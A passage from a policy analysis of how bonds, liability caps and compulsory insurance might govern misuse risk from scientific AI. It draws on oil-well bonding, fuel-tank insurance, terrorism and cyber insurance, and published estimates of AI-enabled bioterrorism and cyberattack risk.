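Companies may have sold these wells for reasons other than avoiding liability. A small company with low costs can sometimes keep a poor well profitable for longer, and wells sold to small companies were more likely to stay in production. The difference in plugging among idle wells is harder to explain by low costs, though buyers may have ended up with the wells that were hardest to plug.

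ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes one such buyer, Remnant, which took over several hundred ageing wells in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Researchers and activists call the practice "the playbook".

An AI company could do something similar by moving an older but still dangerous model into a subsidiary with few assets, or selling the model to a start-up. A licence could prevent this by requiring approval for every transfer and keeping the seller liable until the buyer proved it could pay.

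Self-bonds are weaker still, as the coal industry showed. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest American coal producers, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016 while using self-bonds to guarantee the restoration of their mines. Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million in the bankruptcy. The public escaped the worst outcome, and Peabody replaced its self-bonds with surety bonds when it left bankruptcy in 2017. But all three companies depended on the coal market, so their self-bonds lost value at the same time. Self-bonds from AI companies would have the same weakness if investors left the whole industry after one disaster.

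### Private insurance for fuel tanks

The best test of risk-based premiums comes from petrol stations. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for a leak, usually with at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that provided this cover and paid for most of it with a fuel tax. Owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 a tank each year, whether the tank was new fibreglass or 30 years old and rusting.

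By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
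|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules required owners to replace or upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra reduction prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs.

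The premiums gave owners a reason to replace old tanks early. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, while paying for the new tanks sooner would cost about $2,700. Some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks while federal rules still allowed their use.

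About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period, and the other half came from stations that eventually closed. The stations Michigan lost were more likely to leak, but it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

A weakness of the study is that Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. The actual rate was still lower, at 2.56, but on this comparison private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. Michigan was also the only state in the study that switched, so something else about the state could explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues call for studies of the nine states that later closed their own funds.

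Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks, because one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely. Owners faced a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, and anyone removing a tank had to have the site tested. Unlike a leaking tank, misuse of an AI system leaves no contaminated soil for an inspector to find years later. If premiums rose with each dangerous answer or attempted theft that an operator reported, operators would have a reason to report fewer of them, so a licensing body would need its own access to their records.

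The state funds also had trouble punishing carelessness. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that states often did not use their power to refuse payment to owners who had broken the technical rules, partly because refusing would have left the pollution in the ground. Any compulsory scheme that gives priority to compensating victims will face this problem. It can pay the victims and then recover the money from a careless operator, but only if the operator can still afford to repay it.

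Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work on small firms when other methods do not. Fines after a leak have little effect on an owner who can declare bankruptcy, and owners may ignore safety rules. Insurance has less of an advantage in an industry with only a few licensed operators, because a regulator can inspect each of them closely.

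### Compulsory car insurance

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) found, by contrast, that wider car insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. The study covered all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which many states made insurance compulsory. Its statistical method, instrumental variables, is meant to isolate changes in insurance that did not result from changes in driving.

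They also studied no-fault laws, under which drivers claim mainly from their own insurers and have less right to sue whoever caused the accident. These laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Like a liability cap, a no-fault law reduces what a careless person can expect to pay.

Trout argues that moral hazard grows with the policy limit. *On the Road Again* offers some support for this. Using state data from 1982 to 2006, it finds higher traffic death rates where states raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy. This is an association, and states that raised their minimums may have differed in other ways.

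Other researchers have found no effect of liability on driving. A review on the legal website Jotwell counts nearly a dozen attempts to answer the question and calls the evidence mixed. Mixed results are unsurprising, because drivers could be hurt in a crash whether or not they have insurance, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. An AI operator's staff are in no special danger when a customer misuses the system, so insurance could weaken the operator's reason to be careful more than it weakens a driver's.

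The results for cars and fuel tanks are compatible because the two groups started with different insurance. Michigan's tank owners already had generous cover at a flat price and moved to a price that reflected risk, while many of the drivers had no cover until the law required it. A rich AI company with little insurance for catastrophes is closer to the uninsured driver, since its own money is at stake until someone else agrees to pay. A company with few assets is closer to a small Texas oil producer before it had to post a bond.

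### Caps on malpractice damages

Hospitals provide the most direct evidence on caps. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas limited the non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, that a patient could win in a malpractice case. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared hospitals in these states with hospitals in states that had not changed their rules. They used a federal health agency's safety indicators to count events that good care can usually prevent.

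Preventable harm to patients became more common in the states that adopted caps on malpractice damages. The evidence covers certain non-fatal events, so it does not show that more patients died. States also tend to adopt caps during political fights over malpractice costs, and other changes in their hospitals could have affected the results.

An earlier study, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that malpractice liability plays "at most a modest role" in the quality of care. It used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. Its measures included deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers during childbirth. Many of these depend on things that lawsuits rarely concern, such as whether a patient turns up for screening, so they may be less sensitive to a damage cap than Zabinski and Black's indicators.

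Malpractice insurance may also hide the effect of a cap. American doctors usually pay premiums that depend more on their specialty and location than on their own record, so a cap removes little of a doctor's personal financial risk. Hospitals often bear more of their own losses, so they may respond more strongly to a cap.

The studies suggest that lower damages can reduce care, though probably not by much. A malpractice cap lowers the payment in cases that a hospital faces regularly, so its managers can see the difference in their budget. A cap on liability for a catastrophe lowers a payment that most managers will never have to make. Some may ignore both the risk and the cap, while others may take the cap to mean that they need not worry about the worst cases.

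### The oil-spill cap and Deepwater Horizon

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million per spill. The operator still had to pay all cleanup costs, and the cap did not apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP, which was responsible for the well, soon said it would not rely on the $75 million federal cap on liability for damages. By early 2018 the company put its total cost at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap, although much of that was for cleanup, fines and other items the cap did not cover.

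BP gave up less than it seems by waiving the cap, because a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. BP could also afford to pay, which a small operator could not have done.

The disaster is weak evidence about whether the cap had made BP careless, because its managers might have counted on the cap or might never have thought about it. But BP had tens of billions of dollars at stake, and this was not enough to prevent the accident.

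The exception for broken safety rules could be useful for AI. In the earlier example, an uninsured operator had $8 billion in assets and faced a possible $10 billion disaster. Under an unconditional $5 billion cap, it chose the $2 million option over the $5 million option that was best for society. The cap could instead protect only operators that take the $5 million option.

| Yearly spending on precaution | Operator's yearly cost, unconditional cap | Operator's yearly cost, conditional cap |
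|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 million | $8.0 million |
| $2 million | $4.5 million | $6.0 million |
| $5 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |

The operator now chooses the $5 million option, because spending less would put all its assets at risk. The Price-Anderson cap has no such condition. But a conditional cap requires the regulator to know which precautions to demand, and gives the operator no reason to go beyond them. Victims would also need some assurance of payment if the operator lost the cap and then went bankrupt.

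### From frequent accidents to a rare crime

Michigan's petrol stations reported about 1,600 leaks a year before the switch to private insurance. That was enough for insurers to learn which tanks were dangerous and for researchers to tell whether the new premiums had worked. A researcher needs about 220 losses before a change and 165 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in losses. Michigan's stations reported 220 leaks in about seven weeks. If ten AI operators each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, they would take about 22,000 years to produce 220 disasters.

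An insurer could base its prices on near misses, such as failed thefts, instead of disasters only if near misses predict disasters. Engineers knew that old steel tanks corrode, and corrosion does not adapt to a better tank the way criminals adapt to better security. An insurer could still price some basic security measures sensibly, but it should be less confident in its discounts than Michigan's insurers were in theirs.

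A bond's effect on who enters an industry depends much less on frequent losses, because a surety can examine a company's finances and refuse a bond before the company has harmed anyone. The sale of liabilities to weaker companies is also likely to carry over, because the incentive comes from the difference between the seller's assets and the buyer's. The incentive should be stronger for a disaster costing billions than for a well that costs $40,000 to plug.

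In Texas, production moved from small companies to larger ones that had also posted bonds. An oil field cannot leave the state to avoid the requirement, but dangerous customers can move to an unlicensed AI system. Insured companies' losses and premiums would then fall, but the public might be no safer. A licensing body therefore could not tell from insurance claims alone whether its scheme had reduced the danger to the public or only moved it elsewhere.

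## How insurers have handled deliberate harm

Insurers have long insured against terrorism, cyberattacks and kidnapping, in which criminals adapt to better security. They have usually collected enough in premiums to cover the kinds of attack they anticipated, but they have been much worse at telling which customers were well protected.

### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, standard commercial insurance policies in the United States covered terrorism, according to Hemenway's *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026). Trout adds that insurers charged nothing extra for this cover, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 11 September attacks caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of it, more than they had ever paid for a single event.

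Insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) then excluded terrorism from their policies or charged far more for less coverage. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold. The danger to the airport can hardly have grown that much in a few months, so the old price, the new price or both must have been badly wrong.

Banks often refused to lend for large buildings without terrorism insurance, so construction projects stopped. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* cites the group's own survey, which found that more than $15 billion of property deals stalled or collapsed in the 14 months before Congress acted. The group lobbies for the federal programme that followed, so it has a reason to emphasise the damage.

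Compulsory insurance for AI operators could produce a similar freeze. If insurers withdrew after one disaster, even the most careful operators could not meet the insurance condition on their licences. Price-Anderson avoids this by requiring only as much insurance as the market offers on reasonable terms, but that rule lets the required cover shrink just when the danger has become obvious.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

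Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The act requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, although customers need not buy it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). In return, the federal government promises to pay part of the losses from a large attack.

The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism. The attack must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses, and the attackers must have been trying to coerce the American public or government. The industry's insured losses from certified attacks must also exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the lines of insurance the Act covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above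 the deductible. Insurers and the government together pay at most $100 billion a year.

The table shows how this would work for an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims from a certified attack.

| Part of the claims | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $200 million (the deductible) | $200 million | None |
| Remaining $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
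| Total | $300 million | $400 million |

When total insured losses fall below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The law sets the surcharges at 140% of the amount the Treasury must recover. Businesses across the country would pay them, including those with no connection to the attack.

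Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal backstop, so the government's share costs them no more for a badly guarded building than for a well guarded one. They still have a reason to consider security, because they bear the deductible and a fifth of the losses above it. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that no attack has ever triggered the programme, so its payment rules are untested in practice.

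Terrorism insurance is weakest for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which are the weapons that matter most to scientific AI. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act does not exclude these attacks, and the government would share the losses if a policy covered them. But insurers only have to offer terrorism cover on terms similar to those for other losses, so a property policy that excludes nuclear contamination from any cause can exclude contamination by terrorists too. The main exception is workers' compensation, because state laws do not let insurers exclude such attacks from it.

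Misuse of an AI system could fall outside the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in other ways. Someone who released a pathogen out of a private grudge might not count as a terrorist. Since 2005 the Act has also excluded professional liability insurance, which covers harm caused by a company's services and might be the policy an AI operator held. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, asks whether a programme designed for physical attacks could realistically support insurers after a catastrophic act of cyberterrorism. Certifying an attack as terrorism would be slow at best if investigators needed months to identify who was responsible.

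The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034, and the Senate passed its own seven-year extension in September. The Senate bill would keep the present structure, while the House bill would raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The two chambers still have to agree on one text.

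An earlier lapse, in December 2014, shows how much the private market depends on the Act. Insurers had already filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators, and these took effect automatically, according to the Office of Senator Mike Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. Policyholders lost their cover immediately and without notice. After twelve years of experience, insurers were apparently still unwilling to carry the risk alone.

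But the Act has given insurers better information. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia, and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. The exercise produces damage estimates, but insurers still have to judge how likely an attack is and which customers would suffer least.

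### Terrorism cover for reactors

One such exercise estimated total losses from an attack on nuclear power plants at more than $240 billion, according to Carpenter and colleagues. That is nearly 15 times what the Price-Anderson layers could pay for a single accident.

The reactors' liability insurers could not drop terrorism cover as other insurers had. Price-Anderson covers sabotage and terrorism, so a policy that excluded them would have left operators short of the protection their licences require. The required policy grew from $200 million to $300 million per site in January 2003, soon after the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act became law.

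Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual, also continued to cover terrorism, but it capped what it would pay for a coordinated campaign. If the Treasury has not certified the attacks as acts of terrorism, the mutual treats those within 12 months of each other as one event, and the owners of all the damaged plants share a single limit of $3.24 billion. This protects the mutual's solvency but gives operators no reason to hire better guards. The pressure to improve security came from the NRC, which ordered stronger measures at every reactor after 2001.

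A compulsory scheme can keep terrorism cover in place when the rest of the market withdraws. It was easier for the insurers to keep providing this cover because they had promised only a few hundred million dollars per site.

### NotPetya and the meaning of war

Cyberattacks resemble AI misuse more closely, because the attackers work remotely and a single method can harm thousands of companies. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers around the world and demanded payment to release them. A month later a more destructive program, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian accounting software into the networks of multinational companies. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Trout puts insured losses at $60 million for WannaCry and $3 billion for NotPetya.

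The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck at trial and on appeal. The appeal court held that the exclusion required some involvement of military action and did not apply to an attack that spread through commercial accounting software. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could rule.

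There is no settled case law on what counts as an act of cyber war, according to FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington. Many insurers have responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and by strictly limiting how much cyber cover they sell (Schwarcz and Wolff, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025).

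FDD argues that a war exclusion should apply only to major combat between states within a clear geographic boundary. Insurers have paid for some attacks that governments attributed to other states, but FDD sees signs that insurers are becoming less willing to pay.

The theft of an AI model could lead to the same dispute, and the operator, the insurer and the victims might never learn who the thief worked for. A licence could require policies to cover state-backed theft, but the insurers that excluded state-backed attacks did so because they could not estimate the cost.

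### Whether cyber insurers priced the risk

Insurers judge their pricing by the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a percentage of premiums earned. They usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that premiums were too low or claims were unexpectedly high.

Trout notes that the loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4% in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, and that premiums stayed stable for the next two years. Among the specialist insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only about the worst 5% paid out more than they earned between 2015 and 2017. Even those rarely had ratios above about 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two.

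The low ratio for 2017 shows that cyber insurers had kept most of the damage from NotPetya out of their own policies. It is weaker evidence that insurers as a group had foreseen the damage. Merck's claim alone was nearly half of the insured loss, and Merck made it under property policies, whose insurers thought they had excluded such an attack.

Insurers' record worsened a few years later, when a wave of ransomware claims surprised them and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Ransomware locks a victim's files until someone pays. Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, when remote work created new weaknesses and criminals exploited public fear. Loss ratios later returned to earlier levels, which supports this explanation. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims to 2019 and 2020, which suggests that criminals had begun to change their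 methods before the pandemic.

Cyber insurance has nevertheless been profitable overall, partly because insurers cover so little of the damage. FDD cites a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. American insurers' cyber claims came to about $3 billion in 2023. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes contributed to the profits.

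Insurers have good reason to hold back, because one flaw could produce claims from a large share of their customers at once. Three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, and three companies dominate cloud computing. FDD calls the risk of simultaneous claims "accumulation risk" and wants a federal programme to take on part of it. Insurers of scientific AI would face the same risk if many companies built their products on one operator's model, or if a method for getting past one system's filter worked on the others.

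### Pricing one company's safeguards

An insurer can set premiums that cover its total claims without knowing which customers are careful. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this is roughly what happened in cyber insurance. Insurers mostly sent customers long questionnaires about their security. A company could truthfully say it used encryption even if it had set it up badly. Since the answers revealed so little, most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

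Suppose, in the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, that an insurer fully covers two scientific AI operators of the same size. One spends $5 million a year on precaution, which leaves $1 million a year of expected harm. The other spends nothing and leaves $10 million. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it can charge each $5.5 million a year to cover the $11 million it expects to pay. The careful operator then spends $10.5 million a year in total, $5 million more than the careless one. It could save that $5 million by copying its rival, and because such disasters are so rare, the insurer might not notice the change in its claims for centuries.

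Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude premiums do some good. A premium that rises with revenue makes a company pay more as it expands a risky product, which gives the industry more reason to show that its products are safe. This works best when danger grows with sales, which may not be the case for misuse, since ten customers with advanced laboratory skills could be more dangerous than a million students.

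Trout's other reply is that insurers can refuse to cover customers who lack basic safeguards. Cyber insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. An insurer can set such a requirement without pricing the risk precisely. It only has to be confident that the safeguard helps and able to check that the customer uses it.

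Insurers have become better at checking their customers. Trout says they now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, often with help from cloud companies. FDD agrees that underwriting has become more sophisticated, but says it still relies on what customers report about themselves. Insurers have also generally not used the claims process to punish customers who failed to do what they had promised, perhaps because they feared losing business or losing in court.

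Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and repeatedly, an advantage nuclear insurers never had. An insurer could hire biologists to try to extract dangerous answers from each operator's system, and charge more where they succeeded more often. That would measure customer screening much better than a questionnaire. It would reveal little about the danger of an insider copying the model, so the insurer would also have to inspect the operator's staff controls and security.

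Legal costs help explain why some cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, which Schwarcz and Wolff cite, found that the average company with a data breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating it. When the lawyers stopped investigators from recording or sharing what had gone wrong, both the insured company and the insurer learned less from the attack, and the insurer often could not tell which safeguards had been in place.

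Trout accepts that this happens and agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that governments should require companies to disclose more. But Schwarcz and Wolff think liability insurance will do little for AI safety and prefer direct regulation, although they admit regulators will also struggle to know which safeguards to require. Trout thinks disclosure and clearer liability rules would push insurers towards preventing harm.

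The history of cyber reporting supports starting with disclosure. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would discover and spread the best safeguards. Ten years later Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents to the government, because insurers had not produced the data.

### Risks that insurers had and had not recognised

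Trout's 2025 article compares several kinds of insurance and finds that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they know about, even when they have little data. Their worst losses came from dangers they had not considered.

| Insurance and event | Had insurers recognised the danger? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurance, COVID-19 | Yes, they modelled epidemics and held capital for them | Coped fairly well |
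| Business interruption, COVID-19 | No, they did not foresee long lockdowns | Heavy losses |
| Cyber insurance, 2017 attacks | Yes | Stayed profitable |
| Cyber insurance, 2020–21 | Not the effects of a pandemic | Sharp rise in losses and premiums |
| Terrorism, September 2001 | Not on that scale | Record losses, then withdrawal |
| Reactor accidents | Yes | Profitable, with low limits |

Many business interruption insurers believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed. As with NotPetya, an exclusion that seemed clear to insurers did not protect them from a new kind of loss.

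The comparison is useful, but the categories partly reflect hindsight. Before 2001, insurers knew about terrorism and had paid for attacks, but they had failed to imagine one so large. Some of the successes were also fairly mild tests. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, who tend to have smaller life insurance policies, and a pathogen designed to kill might also be deadly to young people. The nuclear insurers have never had to pay for a major release of radiation.

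Trout hopes that exercises like the Treasury's yearly scenario would help insurers recognise AI catastrophes before they happen. But insurers may respond to a recognised danger by refusing to cover it. In the late 1990s, when many people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000, insurers excluded the resulting losses and pressed customers to fix their systems. Trout expects new exclusions if insurers become alert to catastrophic AI risk and the government does nothing else. AI misuse is already a well-known danger, so an AI operator is more likely to be unable to buy enough cover than to get it too cheaply.

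### Kidnapping and the value of a concentrated market

Trout reports that kidnap insurers have worked hard to keep their policies from encouraging kidnappers, and that scholars credit their success to the small number of companies in the market, many of which operate through Lloyd's of London.

A family that quickly pays a large ransom may get its relative back, but it encourages the kidnappers to ask for more next time. If hundreds of insurers competed for customers, each could offer fast, generous payment and leave the others to face higher demands. The few insurers that sell kidnap coverage will face the same kidnappers again, so they have more reason to hold ransoms down. They use specialist negotiators who refuse to hurry. They also require customers to keep their policies secret and typically reimburse a ransom only after the family has raised the money itself.

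Some anecdotal evidence suggests that banning kidnap insurance has reduced kidnapping, so even a disciplined insurance market may be worse than none. Cyber insurers, who compete more widely, have found it difficult to coordinate. They have also struggled with the way better security at one company can send attackers to another.

A single insurer or mutual covering every licensed AI operator would have a reason to coordinate how operators screen customers, because it would still bear the loss if a customer rejected by one operator caused harm through another. It would have less influence over criminals than kidnap insurers do, unless the criminals wanted money.

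### The policy an AI operator could expect

If insurers treat scientific AI as they have treated these risks, they will probably offer policies with modest limits and set premiums mainly by revenue or number of users. They could also require basic security, such as multi-factor authentication for every employee with access to the model. They would probably exclude attacks by foreign governments and might exclude biological and chemical weapons altogether.

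An operator could then present a genuine insurance certificate that covered almost none of the misuse the licence was meant to address. To prevent this, the licensing body would have to write the required terms itself, as the NRC does with its model policy for reactors. If no insurer would sell on those terms, the government would have to supply part of the cover, make the operators pool their own money, or let them operate without the required cover.

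## Estimating the cost of misuse of scientific AI

A licensing body that wrote its own insurance policy for misuse would still have to decide how much cover to require, and someone would have to calculate a fair premium. Past claims are little help with either task because catastrophic misuse is rare. Biologists faced a similar problem with experiments on dangerous viruses, and one proposal was to charge each project for the risk it creates.

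### Making dangerous research pay for its risk

In 2012 several research groups created strains of bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. The US government later suspended funding for such work and commissioned a study from Gryphon Scientific of the work's risks and benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of a laboratory accident but described the benefits only in words.

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) argues that funders can add a project's expected harm to its cost without putting a number on its benefits, because their committees already judge whether uncertain research is worth its cost. Suppose a $1 million project has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected toll is one death. If the government values a life at $10 million,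 the committee should treat the project as costing $11 million, and would probably prefer a safer one that promised similar results.

A government could have insurers price the risk by making laboratories liable for accidents and requiring them to buy insurance. It could also commission its own risk assessment and charge each laboratory the expected cost.

The case for insurance is that insurers profit from pricing risk accurately, so lobbying would sway them less than it would sway officials. Strict liability would also cover accidents for which nobody is clearly to blame. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any one party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost.

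The case against insurance is that the market would be small, and an insurer might spend more on modelling the risk than it could earn. A severe pandemic would also bankrupt the largest reinsurers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore accept that an insurance scheme might need a cap. They do not think Price-Anderson has solved the problem, because operators set nothing aside for the retrospective premium and the whole nuclear industry is left with a large uninsured risk. They suggest catastrophe bonds instead, where investors pay in advance and lose their money if the disaster happens.

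Insurance also works less well when the harm is deliberate. If terrorists used information from a published paper, victims would face a long legal dispute over whether the laboratory was liable. A government charge avoids this dispute because the laboratory pays in advance, regardless of who later uses its results. Gryphon judged the risk from deliberate acts to be at least as large as the risk from accidents, so a scheme that priced only accidents would leave out at least half the risk. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that insurance best suits research whose main risk is accidental.

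By that reasoning, a charge would suit scientific AI better than insurance, at least for misuse. But the officials who set a charge gain nothing from getting it right, and AI companies have far more money for lobbying than university laboratories do.

Farquhar and colleagues would consider forbidding insurers to raise a laboratory's premium after it reports an accident, so that laboratories keep reporting. The same rule for AI would prevent insurers from using some of the best evidence about which operators are careless.

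### From test results to a yearly loss

AI companies already test whether their systems could help someone do serious harm. Since 2025, several research teams have tried to use the test scores to estimate risk, which the scores alone don't measure.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), by a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimates the risk of epidemics started deliberately by one person or a very small group. The model multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with relevant training, the share who would try in a given year and the number of deaths if an epidemic followed. If a test found that an AI system makes many more science graduates technically capable of such an attack, changing that one quantity would give a new yearly probability. Because such attacks are rare, most of the other quantities rest on historical cases, comparisons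 with other crimes and expert judgment.

Righetti estimates that a large increase in AI help, without new safeguards, would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. The 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%. The range for total expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion at the same value per life.

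The dollar value placed on each life is a choice. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, GovAI's web page for the report, gives about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage. This implies $12 million per life, compared with about $8.3 million in the full report.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so by the experts' reasoning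 the higher figure applied when the survey appeared.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked a small panel about cyberattacks by programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as NotPetya did. They asked how likely an attack costing at least $10 billion would be in 2026 if AI gave many more hackers a skill that few now have.

| Source | Event | Yearly chance without the AI capability | With it |
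|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by an individual or tiny group | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers (median) | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Halstead and Righetti, experts | Computer worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% |
| Halstead and Righetti, superforecasters | The same | About 5% | 15% |

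The estimates agree fairly well that the capability would multiply the risk by three to seven. They are less independent than they look, because Righetti's reviewers had read the report they were judging and the worm panel had read a draft of the worm report. Righetti also co-wrote the full version of the 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025).

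The dollar estimates are much less consistent, even when they come from the same people. The worm panel's probabilities imply about $2.4 billion of expected damage a year from the first major attack, without the new AI capability. When Halstead and Righetti asked directly about total yearly damage, the median answer was $15 billion without the capability and $67 billion with it. They find the $15 billion implausible because it is about ten times what past attacks suggest. The panel also answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at this kind of work than its predecessors. The median expert had expected AI to reach the key skill in 2031, which Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

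Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Errors in these figures also multiply, so if all four are twice their true values, the result is 16 times the true value.

To estimate the figures for one of the nine models, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed and then revised their answers. A computer drew values at random from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Because consulting experts is slow and expensive, they used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight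 models.

In the case where both groups gave estimates, the humans sometimes expected an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that experts could see precisely where they disagree. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not make the estimates a good basis for setting an insurance premium.

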